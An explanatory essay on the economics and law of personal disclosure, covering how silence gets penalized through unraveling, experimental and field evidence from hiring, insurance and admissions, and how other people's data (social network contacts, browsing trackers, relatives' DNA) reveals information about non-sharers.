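In those settings, people must interpret the silence. An inference system in the receiver's role could meet the requirement of correct reasoning without modeling anyone's motives. Suppose an insurer refits its model every year using the later claims of customers who stayed silent. As the fittest customers leave the silent group, the model's estimate for the rest would fall from 60 to 40, then 30, then 20. A software agent with access to a customer's records could speed this up by sending proof in seconds, which would lower c and leave fewer people silent out of inertia.

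### How control can become pressure

Peppet brought this theory into privacy law in 2011. Legal scholars had mainly worried about companies that assemble scattered data to sort people without their involvement. Peppet expected companies to ask people for proof directly and reward them for supplying it. An early example was the car insurer Progressive, which offered drivers up to 25% off if they let it monitor them. About 10,000 customers had enrolled.

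Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified records that a person could share with a click. A hospital's digital signature would show that a medical record was genuine, and an employer's computer would confirm a salary. Such records would be more reliable than the fragments a background check turns up, which may belong to someone else with the same name. People whose existing data made them look worse than they were would have a particular reason to share their verified records.

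Once such records are easy to share, unraveling turns the discount for sharing into a penalty for refusing. Peppet argues that giving people control over their records doesn't prevent this, because companies can ask people to share records they control.

Sometimes a company can learn from people's agreement to be monitored without receiving the data. Another car insurer, AnPac, gave discounts to families who installed a device that reported a teenager's driving to the parents. AnPac didn't see the reports, but it treated the parents' willingness to use the device as a sign of a responsible household.

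Frank Pasquale, who reviewed Peppet's article for Jotwell in 2012, explained why this undermines rules based on consent. Such rules assume that people are relatively free to refuse, which becomes less realistic when they must compete for jobs or insurance by revealing their pasts. As one possible response, Pasquale considered limiting what anyone can lose. If the insurer in the five-applicant example had to pay everyone at least $50, the applicants with scores of 20 and 40 would receive $50 whether or not they disclosed, even though the insurer could still infer from their silence that their scores were low.

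Peppet's argument seems strongest for certificates, because under the cost model unraveling should go further with them than with continuous monitoring. Digital signatures make records cheaper to check, but they don't make people dislike surveillance any less. Someone who shows a certificate once may give up almost no privacy, whereas someone who lets a tracker record every journey may give up a great deal. Peppet didn't regard the end of privacy as inevitable, and went on to compare legal rules that could limit unraveling.

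### Selective disclosure and the EU wallet

A digital credential with *selective disclosure* lets its holder prove one fact without showing the rest of the document. In a common design, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, computes a short code from the pair, and signs the list of codes. The holder proves a fact by revealing it and its random number. The receiver recomputes the code and checks that it appears on the signed list, but can't work out the other facts from their codes.

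Selective disclosure protects facts that the receiver doesn't need. For example, a customer can prove to a bar that they are over 18 without revealing their name or address. But it also means that proving the fact the receiver does want has fewer downsides. If a type of credential always contains the same fields, the receiver also knows what else the holder could have proved.

Whether people can still hide within a broad category depends on the decision being made. The bar treats a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old alike, so neither gains by proving an exact age. An insurer that sets a different bonus for every score gives applicants a reason to prove their exact scores. Suppose the five applicants could prove only whether they scored at least 60. Those with 60, 80 and 100 would prove it and receive $80 each, while the other two would receive $30 each. If exact scores were also provable, the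 applicant with 100 would show theirs to get the full $100, and both groups would unravel.

The EU's digital identity wallet will bring such credentials into wide use. Every member state was supposed to offer one by December 24, 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 had done so. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still developing certification requirements. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups had warned that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track.

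*EU Digital Identity Wallet*, a page from VARAM, the responsible Latvian ministry, promises that users will decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. Peppet argues that this kind of control may not be enough. Using the wallet is voluntary, and *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), says that people can still identify themselves in other ways, such as with an ID card. That protects people who don't want the wallet, but it doesn't stop a company from drawing conclusions about someone who has the wallet and declines to prove a particular fact.

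For now, not having a wallet reveals little about a person, because most Europeans can't yet get one. In Dye's terms, q is low. It will rise as countries launch their wallets and more businesses accept them. In its guide *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, the compliance firm GDPRLocal expects regulated sectors to start accepting them about a year after the deadline.

The pressure to disclose will also depend on which facts governments certify. Latvia's wallet will hold education records and disability certificates, among other documents. A job applicant with a degree will be able to prove it easily, so an applicant who doesn't may look unqualified. But an applicant without a disability has no certificate to show, so an employer can't tell whether someone who shows nothing has no certificate or is keeping one private. That protection would weaken if governments began certifying that a person has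 no disability.

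## Do people and markets punish silence in practice?

In theory, if people can easily prove their news and receivers reason well, only the person with the worst news stays silent. Economists and psychologists have tested this with volunteers in experiments and with job applicants, drivers and students who had something real to lose. They have mostly found that this unraveling is only partial. People with good news tend to disclose it, but others who would also gain from disclosing keep quiet, and receivers often judge those silent people too favorably.

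### Receivers who think too well of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. A sender learns a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. Showing the number is free and lying is impossible, so only a sender with a 1 should have nothing to gain from showing it. In the experiment, senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown.

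Unraveling was partial mainly because many receivers thought silent senders had better numbers than they really did, and guessed accordingly. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so silence was often sensible. A sender with a 2 who expects receivers to guess 2.5 after silence does better by saying nothing. This was the pattern when receivers didn't get repeated feedback, but play moved toward the theoretical prediction when they did.

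Competition doesn't necessarily make people more skeptical of silence. *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) describes an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which buyers trusted silent sellers too much, especially when sellers competed.

Employers don't always assume the worst about applicants who withhold information. *Failure of unravelling theory?* (Lane and Zhou, 2022) reports a field experiment in which some job applicants disclosed their grades and others didn't. Employers treated applicants who left out the grade much like those who disclosed a middling one. If unraveling had been complete, employers would have treated the applicants who left it out like those with the lowest grade.

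### How one holdout can stop the process

Receivers' mistakes are only part of the explanation. Benndorf's *Privacy and Economics* describes an experiment, published with Kübler and Normann in 2015, that replaced employers with a fixed rule. Each group had six workers with different productivities, and everyone knew the six values. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus a cost of 100. Those who stayed silent each earned the average productivity of all the silent workers. The groups stayed together for 15 rounds and rotated through three sets of productivities.

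The table shows the pay in one of these sets. The third column is for the case where all better workers have revealed and all worse ones are silent.

| Productivity | Pay for revealing | Pay for silence if all better workers reveal | Pay for silence if nobody reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 507 | 483 | 483 |
| 582 | 482 | 458 | 483 |
| 551 | 451 | 427 | 483 |
| 510 | 410 | 386 | 483 |
| 448 | 348 | 324 | 483 |
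| 200 | 100 | 200 | 483 |

Five of the six workers should reveal, or 83.3%. According to Benndorf and colleagues, participants revealed only slightly more than half the time.

The last column suggests a possible reason. If the best worker stays silent, the second-best would earn 482 by revealing and 483 by staying silent, so silence is better for that worker and for everyone below. A worker in the middle should reveal only if they trust everyone above them to work out that they should reveal, and to do it. Benndorf and colleagues found that workers who needed more steps of this reasoning were less likely to reveal.

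Their 2025 experiment tested this explanation by making the reasoning easier. In some groups, they lowered the cost of revealing so that one silent worker could no longer halt the process. They also gave some groups five minutes to decide. During that time, participants could see everyone's current choice and the pay for each option, and could change their minds as often as they liked. In the groups with both changes, 95% revealed. An insurance app that showed customers their current price with and without tracking would recreate some of these conditions.

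People were also more reluctant to disclose a fact that seemed private. In the 2015 experiment, some instructions described the hidden fact as the worker's health, while others used neutral language. Disclosure was about ten percentage points higher with the neutral wording. No participant was revealing real medical information, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

Benndorf (2018) then put people in the employers' role. Workers again disclosed too little, and the employers made this worse by bidding less competitively for workers who revealed their productivity. This gave some workers less reason to reveal it than they would have had in a fully competitive market.

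### Distrust of people who decline to answer

The psychological evidence seems at first to contradict the finding that receivers are too lenient. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge someone who declines to answer a personal question. Observers trusted such people less, even when the question was about something flattering, such as donating blood.

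In the first experiment, participants chose between two potential dates who had filled in a questionnaire about five kinds of bad behavior, including stealing. According to Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*, one had given the same answer, such as "Frequently", to all five questions. The other had given that answer to three questions and ticked "Choose not to answer" for the other two. Almost 80% of participants preferred the person who had answered everything.

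According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it’s better to reveal* (2016), when the answer was "Frequently", 64% of participants preferred the person who admitted everything to the one who withheld two answers. They did so even though the person who withheld could at worst have been just as bad. The experiment had 126 participants, and John repeated it several times because the result was so surprising.

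In two follow-up experiments, participants were less interested in someone who had chosen not to give answers than in someone whose answers had been lost in a computer glitch, which showed that the decision to withhold mattered. They liked a complete questionnaire best.

In another experiment, participants chose between two job applicants. One admitted that their lowest final exam grade at school was an F, while the other declined to answer. Eighty-nine percent of participants chose the applicant with the F. Yet when asked to guess the other applicant's lowest grade, they guessed it was better than an F.

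This result helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Participants didn't assume the worst about the missing grade, just as many receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment didn't about the missing number. But the participants still held the refusal against the applicant because they saw it as a sign of untrustworthiness. Someone who declines to answer may therefore keep the fact private and still lose the job. A guessing game can't measure this penalty for seeming untrustworthy, since the receiver only estimates a number.

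People seem not to expect their silence to count against them. When participants imagined that they occasionally smoked marijuana and that a job application asked about drugs, 70% chose not to answer. Those playing employers were more interested in applicants who admitted their drug use than in those who didn't answer. Unraveling largely failed because the applicants misjudged how their silence would look. But these were imagined jobs, and a real employer might have a rule against hiring anyone who admits using drugs.

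John told the Los Angeles Times that the advice to answer applies when someone asks a direct question and expects a reply. It doesn't follow that people should volunteer every embarrassing fact.

### Pay that applicants volunteer

Several US states began passing salary-history bans in 2017 to reduce gender and racial pay gaps. The bans forbid employers to ask applicants about their past pay, but applicants may still volunteer it, and well-paid ones may have a reason to.

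Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020) surveyed Americans in the labor force for *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* and found that 25% always disclosed their salary, 17% never did, and 58% disclosed it only if asked. A ban on asking works as intended for that last group as long as their choice doesn't depend on what others do.

In *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024), Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed American workers in 2019 and 2021 about their recent job searches. Even when a ban prevented employers from asking, 28% of them volunteered their salary. Another 47% would do so if enough other candidates did, leaving only about a quarter silent. Unraveling was partial at the time, but it could go much further if workers believed that most of their competitors were disclosing. Men were more likely than women to volunteer their pay, and women reported greater drawbacks to disclosing, especially psychological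 and cultural ones.

Recruiters made negative inferences about job candidates who didn't disclose their salary in a field experiment by Agan, Cowgill and Gee, *Salary History and Employer Demand*. The experiment involved hundreds of recruiters and more than 2,000 job applications, and randomly varied whether the application asked about salary and whether the candidate disclosed it. An earlier version of the study found that recruiters punished women less than men for silence, because they correctly expected women to disclose less often at any salary. A low-paid woman who stayed silent was therefore partly protected by the other women who stayed silent for reasons unrelated to their pay.

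Recruiters took a high salary mainly as a sign that a candidate had other options, and less as a sign of quality. Candidates who disclosed high pay received higher offers but fewer callbacks, so even well-paid candidates had a reason to withhold their salary.

Salary history bans seem to have worked even though some applicants still volunteer their pay. Economists have found that the bans narrowed gender and racial pay gaps. When Agan and colleagues used their experimental results to simulate a ban, the gender gap in salary offers shrank considerably among candidates who were called back, while the gender balance of callbacks didn't change. But offers were lower overall, especially for men.

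### Drivers who decline a tracker

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses data on more than one million drivers, along with competitors' prices, to study a major US car insurer's program that offered possible discounts to drivers who accepted short-term tracking. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts.

However, many customers were reluctant to sign up for the tracker even when they could have saved money, so the insurer had to offer large discounts to attract them. Jin and Vasserman estimate that, given the competition the insurer faced, this reluctance kept the unmonitored group from shrinking to only the worst drivers. Because some careful drivers stayed in it, declining the tracker remained a fairly weak sign of bad driving.

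Drivers who accepted monitoring also became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. An insurer that simply compared the accidents of monitored and unmonitored drivers would therefore overestimate how much a refusal reveals about a driver's risk, because monitoring causes part of the difference.

Sharing the data more widely wouldn't necessarily increase disclosure. Jin and Vasserman also estimated that if the insurer had to make its monitoring data public, it would gain less from collecting the data, so it would monitor fewer drivers, and customers would be worse off overall.

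### Students who withheld good scores

Applicants to Dartmouth College withheld test scores that would have helped them. During the pandemic, the college stopped requiring scores from the SAT and ACT, the main US admissions tests. In a 2024 study, Dartmouth researchers Cascio, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine examined what happened when applicants could choose whether to submit their scores. The College Fix's *'Convinced by the data'* explains that colleges can see scores after the admissions process ends, so the researchers could look at what applicants had withheld.

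Researchers found that some low-income students had withheld test scores that would have significantly helped their applications. A researcher told Fortune (2024) that submitting them might have tripled some applicants' chances of admission. Some rejected applicants had scores of 1450 or 1500 out of 1600, which one person involved called "really outstanding" (quoted by KQED).

These students misunderstood which scores counted as good news. Dartmouth compares an applicant's score with the average at their high school, so a score that is ordinary for Dartmouth can be impressive for someone from a school with few advantages. According to Dartmouth's *FAQ*, students whose scores were strong for their schools often withheld them because they fell below the college's average or middle range. Dartmouth had stopped publishing those figures, but the conventional wisdom that applicants should withhold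 scores below them persisted.

Unraveling was partial here because applicants didn't know how the college ranked them, so some who withheld their scores were people it would have been pleased to admit. An admissions officer who assumed the worst about every missing score would have misjudged these applicants, and even one who assumed nothing couldn't have given them credit for scores they didn't submit. Dartmouth responded by requiring scores again, which stops applicants from withholding scores that would have helped them but also from withholding bad ones.

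### When the receiver is a model

People often withhold too much information, and those who interpret their silence often estimate the missing fact too favorably. An insurer could correct the second error by using a model that it keeps refitting to silent customers' later claims.

Some of the leniency would remain, because much of it is justified. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who haven't shared their fitness scores. Seven hundred never read the offer and have an average score of 60, while 300 declined because they expected a poor result and have an average of 20. A manager who ignored their silence might estimate 60 for everyone. A fitted model would estimate 48, which is still generous to the 300 but unfair to the 700.

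The 300 would lose that protection if the insurer recorded who had opened the offer and declined. The recruiters who judged women's silence less harshly than men's were already making a rough adjustment of this kind.

Whether a model reproduces the distrust that John and colleagues found depends on what it is trained to predict. A model that predicts job performance should rank a silent applicant below one who disclosed an F only if silent applicants perform worse. A model trained to imitate recruiters' past choices would reproduce their distrust.

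An employer may also lack the data to correct its mistakes, because it never sees how well the silent applicants it rejected would have done the job. Dartmouth was unusual because it could check the scores of people it had turned away.

Direct measurements are scarce. The automated employers in Benndorf and colleagues' experiments are a useful stand-in because, as a well-fitted model would learn to do, they paid silent workers exactly what those workers were worth on average. The disclosure rate was still only slightly above half in the main version of the 2015 experiment. Replacing lenient people with an accurate machine may therefore leave unraveling incomplete, because the people deciding whether to disclose still have to work out what to do. In another experiment, people tried to stop an algorithm from guessing a personal attribute by choosing which of six attributes to disclose, and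 fewer than 40% of their decisions were the best available.

Language models have also played the receiver. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five models from 2025 played both roles in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and chose which to mention. The receiver could check a few claims, at a cost, and then had to estimate every fact, including those the sender left out.

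Mahmud and colleagues measured the receivers' "pessimism" about omitted facts:

pessimism = sum over omitted facts of weight × (average value expected beforehand − receiver's estimate)

The weights reflect how important each fact is to the receiver and sum to 1. A score of zero means the receiver on balance treated omitted facts as average. With 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10, so they penalized silence slightly. With 24 facts, GPT-4.1 mini, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash scored between −0.02 and 0.

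The senders left out much more in the larger games. The score is summed over all omitted facts, so it would have risen if each omission had drawn the same suspicion. Instead, it fell to about zero. This resembles the leniency of human receivers, but it may have been reasonable, because senders had to give something up to make a claim and so could have an innocent reason to leave a fact out.

Silence may still have hurt the senders. Gemini left out the most and had the lowest average payoff as a sender across the two game sizes. It also gave by far the least convincing justifications, so its omissions may not fully explain the low payoff.

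The experiment had no human receivers for comparison, and its models weren't fitted to records of what silent senders were hiding. Leemann and colleagues studied insurance models that were fitted to data and did penalize non-sharers, but didn't compare them with human underwriters. The claim that fitted models will penalize silence more than people do is therefore based mainly on reasoning, not measurement. To test it, researchers could have people and a fitted model assess the same silent applicants, compare their estimates with the truth, and then let the applicants respond over several rounds.

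## What can be learned about someone from other people's data?

An insurer could use other people's records to estimate the fitness of someone who declined its fitness app, even if it ignored the refusal itself. This works because people resemble those they are connected to, and other people's records often show who those connections are.

Friends tend to be close in age, live in the same area and share political views, a resemblance social scientists call *homophily*. Relatives share genes. A link between friends can be informative even if they aren't alike, as long as friendships follow a regular pattern. In one network that the researcher David Garcia studied, straight women were more likely to be friends with men, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

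A new member who lets a social network read their address book gives the company the phone numbers and email addresses of people who have never joined. If someone without an account appears in five uploaded address books, the company can link them to five acquaintances. Katharina Zweig, a researcher quoted in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012), pointed out that non-members have no agreement with the company. An AI system that compiles a dossier on someone can similarly draw on their relatives' posts.

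### How much a group gives away about one member

Suppose people's fitness scores have a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how uncertain an inferrer is about a person it knows nothing about. Suppose also that people belong to groups, such as families, and that 0.4 of the variance comes from something all members of a group share. The other 0.6 comes from differences between members of the same group.

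If an inferrer knows which group a non-sharer belongs to, and has the exact scores of n other members, its best estimate uses their average. The variance that remains is

remaining variance = 1 − 0.4² / (0.4 + 0.6/n)

The term 0.6/n is the noise that the other members' individual differences leave in the average. It shrinks as more of them share.

| Other members who share | Variance left about the non-sharer | Typical error (square root of the variance) |
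|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Data from ten people who share it removes almost nine tenths of the uncertainty that other people's data can remove, and data from the next ninety removes little more. The 0.6 that other people's data cannot remove is the individual part, which is all that a person protects by refusing to share. This part is most of the uncertainty in this example, so even unlimited data on the group reduces the inferrer's typical error by less than a quarter.

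The split between 0.4 and 0.6 depends on how finely the inferrer can sort people. If it can also match the non-sharer with relatives of the same age who do the same kind of work, the common part might rise to 0.7, leaving only 0.3 to protect. The calculation also assumes that non-sharers are typical of their groups. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the radio listeners who rated mainly songs they liked.

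### Friends who joined first

A guess about someone who never joined a social network is hard to test, because the network has no record of the right answer. Researchers therefore test their methods on people who did join. They predict something about a person from other members' data, as if that person had not yet joined, and compare the prediction with what the person's own profile later showed.

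In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities, labeled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and assumed that some members had uploaded their address books. They then used a model to predict whether two non-members with a mutual friend on the network knew each other. The model used only the pattern of links, without anyone's age, sex or location. Its AUC was at least 0.85, even under cautious assumptions about how many students had joined and shared their contacts. The researchers didn't know the order in which students had really joined, so they simulated the process, and how students came to join made little difference to the results.

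The Internet Archive saved the public pages of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, before the site dropped its social features. Users' ID numbers showed the actual order in which they had joined. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, used the first 20 million accounts, of which about 3.4 million had public profiles. They examined the network at successive points in its growth, each time treating everyone who joined later as a non-user.

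Friendster's archive didn't show who had uploaded a contact list, so the researchers assumed in turn that 50%, 70% and 90% of members had. Each time, they deleted the links between non-users and any member assumed not to have uploaded one. A model trained on members then predicted each non-user's gender and sexual orientation from the friends and friends of friends who were still visible.

They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa:

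κ = (share correct − share correct by chance) / (1 − share correct by chance)

If chance would give 30% and the model gets 44% right, κ is 0.14/0.70, or 0.2. A perfect model scores 1. On the fitted lines, κ rose modestly as the network grew from nothing to its full size, by 0.12 if half of members uploaded their contacts and by 0.16 if 90% did. The model got 52% right among non-users with at least one visible friend, but always answering "heterosexual man" might have done nearly as well, since 47% of the users who had stated an orientation were heterosexual men.

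The gain varied widely between groups. It was about twice the average for bisexual women, but the model never learned to recognize lesbian women. Sarigol and colleagues also studied people who had joined but kept their orientation private. As more of the other members stated theirs, predictions improved about 12 times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men. Other people's openness can therefore reveal the most about those whom exposure would harm most.

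*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) extended the audit to relationship status and used it to test what Garcia calls the shadow profile hypothesis, that data from a service's users predict personal information about non-users. It used a simpler predictor than the earlier audit, which Garcia's slides *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* describe as an unsupervised prediction from friends. The predictor used the mix of attributes among a person's friends without first training on known answers. Predictions for both attributes improved as the network grew and as more users disclosed their contacts, and growth mattered more when more users disclosed.

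A friend reveals a non-user only by both joining and uploading a contact list, so the rates of joining and uploading multiply. Suppose a non-user has 40 friends. If 20% of people have joined and half of those have uploaded their contacts, about four of the friends reveal the non-user to the company. If 80% have joined and 90% of those have uploaded, about 29 do. Even a small network can find most non-users. If only 10% of people join and half of those upload, the chance that at least one of the 40 friends does both is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, assuming that the friends decide independently.

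### Finding a town from friends on Twitter

Garcia then repeated the test on a network that was still running. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) used a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and the posts of 68,447 people whom those users had mentioned at least four times. Account dates showed who had joined first. Each post was labelled with the app that sent it, and the researchers assumed that everyone who had used Twitter's phone app, more than 78% of the people in the data, had shared their contacts.

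One method predicted where someone lived by taking the friends who had joined earlier and shared their contacts, and picking the city most common among them. It named the right city 32% of the time, and half of its predictions were within 68.7 km of the person's actual location. With the same number of randomly chosen users instead of friends, the median error was 6,308.9 km. Earlier studies that used all available information, including the person's own, had typical errors of 28 to 57 km, so this crude method came fairly close to their accuracy without any data from the person.

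The error fell as the number of visible friends rose. Friends revealed much less about how people described themselves. Across the whole sample, predictions of what a user's short biography said were no better than random. They beat chance only for people with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter.

Everyone in these audits eventually joined the network, and people who never join may have fewer or different friends there. The Twitter study also identified friends from conversations after the person signed up. The person may have met some of those friends on Twitter, in which case no earlier address book would have recorded the connection. Garcia and colleagues note that their sample may not represent the population, so the results don't show that shadow profiles are possible for everyone, only for some people. They found no evidence that Twitter had built shadow profiles.

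### What friends' posts say about a person's own words

Friends' posts alone can provide 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting what a person will write, according to *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017; published in a journal in 2019). The researchers collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most.

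The researchers built no model to make predictions. They estimated *entropy*, the average number of bits of uncertainty about a person's next word. To measure what a friend's posts B contribute to predicting a person's posts A, they went through A word by word and found the shortest run of words starting there that hadn't already appeared in B. The estimate is

h = N_A · log₂N_B / (sum of the run lengths)

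N_A and N_B are the numbers of words in the person's posts and the friend's posts. Long runs mean that the person often repeats phrases the friend has used, which lowers h. If the friend has written 16,384 words, log₂N_B is 14, and runs that average two words give an h of 7 bits. That is like choosing among 2⁷, or 128, equally likely words.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into Π, the highest share of next words that any method could predict. With a vocabulary of V words,

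h = −Π·log₂Π − (1 − Π)·log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π)·log₂(V − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, and the third is the uncertainty about which other word is correct if it is wrong. A typical user in the study had an entropy of 6.6 bits and a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, which gives a Π of about 54%.

Bagrow and colleagues found that eight or nine friends were enough to provide as much information as a person's own past posts. They then extended their curves to an unlimited number of friends.

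| Posts available to the predictor | Highest possible share of next words predicted |
|---|---|
| The person's own | about 53% |
| Unlimited strangers' | 51.2% |
| Unlimited friends' | 60.8% |
| Unlimited friends' and the person's own | 64.0% |

The 95% figure is 60.8 divided by 64.0. Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could in principle profile someone who had left it or never joined. They also found that friends who often mentioned a person revealed more about that person, but how often the person mentioned those friends made little difference. Being more guarded therefore has a limited effect on a person's exposure.

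But the table also shows why the 95% doesn't measure how much of someone's private life their friends reveal. Strangers' posts get to 51.2%, already 80% of 64.0, because people who write in English use many of the same short phrases and discuss the same news. Friends' posts add less than ten percentage points. Predicting that "you" follows "thank" also reveals nothing about the writer's health or politics. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise describes the core of the method as estimating the entropy of language sequences.

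The figures are also upper limits, which a real system may not reach. The friends in the study had been talking to the person on Twitter. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that friends may post differently once someone leaves, so their later posts may reveal less about that person.

In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) collected 6.25 million posts from more than 5,000 users and their contacts, and measured how uncertain large language models were about each user's posts. Individual posts were surprisingly hard to predict, about as predictable overall as financial news without any context. The user's own history was the most useful context, contrary to the idea that a person's circle is just as informative. Much of the uncertainty came from hashtags and the names of accounts that users mentioned. The results were the same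 when they trained the models further on the extra posts instead of including those posts in the prompt.

Friends' posts may still reveal someone's home town, religion or new baby, because a single sentence can state such a fact outright. That sentence would barely affect a measure of next-word accuracy.

### What Facebook could do and what it is known to have done

Other people's data can also help a company interpret the traces a non-user leaves while browsing. Many websites carry Facebook's "Like" buttons or invisible tracking code, which can send the company a record of each visit. *Facebook Shadow Profiles* (Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues, 2022) found this technology on 52% of the websites visited by a representative sample of American internet users. Those sites accounted for 40% of the sample's browsing time. A German summary by Ullrich, Peukert and colleagues, *Plattformen wie Facebook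 können mehr als die Hälfte der Internetaktivität beobachten*, puts that share at 41% for Facebook users and 38% for non-users.

A browsing history alone doesn't include a person's name, age or gender. Facebook's users tell the company their age and gender, and they visit many of the same sites as non-users. Aguiar and colleagues showed that a model trained on users' data can link browsing patterns to personal attributes and use those links to estimate the attributes of non-users. They describe this as a data externality that users impose on non-users. According to the German summary, up to 65% of such estimates were correct, which is fairly weak for an attribute with two equally common values, since random guessing would be right half the time.

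In *Data hunters*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Aguiar expresses surprise at how much Facebook "uses these shadow profiles". But the research measured where the tracking code was present and what a company could infer from it, not how Facebook used the profiles. The 2022 abstract describes only the extent of profiling that Facebook "may engage in".

Sarigol and colleagues quote terms of service in which Facebook said it received information about people from their friends, for example when friends uploaded contacts or tagged someone in a photo. In 2013 a Facebook bug exposed private information about six million users, and some of them discovered that the company held phone numbers they had never given it. Company officials argued that this wasn't a breach of privacy because other members had supplied the data voluntarily. The people affected were Facebook users, so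 the incident doesn't prove that the company kept similar files on people who didn't use the site.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a US House committee on April 11, 2018, that Facebook collected data on non-users for security reasons, such as stopping outsiders from copying public information in bulk. Asked about shadow profiles, he denied knowing about them, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Privacy beyond the individual* (Garcia, 2019). The company later told Congress in writing that it didn't create profiles of non-users who visited sites with its tools.

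Facebook has acknowledged collecting data about non-users, and researchers have shown that such data can support inferences about them, but there is no public proof that Facebook drew those inferences. This lack of proof matters less for someone who joins later. Bekos and Kourtellis (2022) found in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Facebook Web Tracking with Invisible Pixels* that Facebook could, under some conditions, match a new account to browsing it had recorded anonymously as far back as 2015.

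### Relatives' DNA

With DNA, the resemblance between people follows known rules. Full siblings share about 50% of their DNA on average, first cousins 12.5% and third cousins 0.8%. Suppose one person in 400 carries a disease-causing variant. If an untested person's sibling tests positive, that person's chance of carrying it rises from 0.25% to about 50%. A positive test in a third cousin raises it only to about 1%.

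A third cousin's DNA can reveal who a person is, even though it reveals almost nothing about that person's health. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests and found that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative. A database covering only 2% of a population would turn up such a relative for nearly everyone in that population.

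This is because people have many distant cousins. If someone has 200 third cousins, and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the probability that at least one is there is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. With a 0.5% chance each, it is still 63%. This calculation ignores that some third cousins share no detectable DNA.

After a DNA match, an investigator traces the matched relatives' family trees back to their common ancestors, finds those ancestors' other descendants, and narrows the list by age, sex and location. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how Erlich and colleagues used this approach on an anonymous woman in a research project. They compared her DNA with profiles on GEDmatch, a website where people upload test results to find relatives, and worked out her surname from the relatives they found.

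Police had already used the method to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, through a fourth cousin's data on the genealogy site GEDmatch, according to *The law of genetic privacy*, a 2019 legal review. A forensics company then submitted samples from 100 other cases and found close matches for 20. GEDmatch changed its policy to allow police searches for the perpetrators of murders and sexual assaults. In May 2019, it hid users' profiles from the police unless the users opted in. That November, The New York Times reported that a Florida judge had let a detective search the whole database, including the profiles of users who had not opted in.

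None of these rules gave a choice to the relatives of people who uploaded their data. A user who opts in makes siblings and distant cousins easier to find, and those relatives cannot opt out. In March 2026, *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit*, by Di Scala, Grisedale and colleagues, described identifying unknown people through their relatives as a rapidly developing practice, which investigators also use to identify human remains.

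Databases that help people find relatives can leak personal information in other ways. *Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases*, a 2020 paper, describes how an attacker could upload chosen genetic data and learn about other users from the segments that match. According to the paper, GEDmatch was substantially more vulnerable than three other services, partly because those services revealed less about where in the genome the matches were. In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen elsewhere to break into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe. They then used the company's feature for finding relatives to get information about roughly 6.9 million other customers. Those customers had chosen to be visible to their relatives, but their own accounts were not breached.

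A relative's DNA could also affect how companies treat someone. *My sister's keeper?*, a 2008 study of what one sibling's genome reveals about another's, notes that the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a US law passed that year, would limit discrimination by employers and health insurers. Life, disability and long-term care insurance remained risks. The study presents insurers' use of such inferences as a possibility, whereas police searches through relatives are well documented.

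### Why companies can buy data too cheaply

If other people's data have already partly revealed an attribute of a person, that person has less to protect and may accept a lower price for the rest. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how this affects the price of data.

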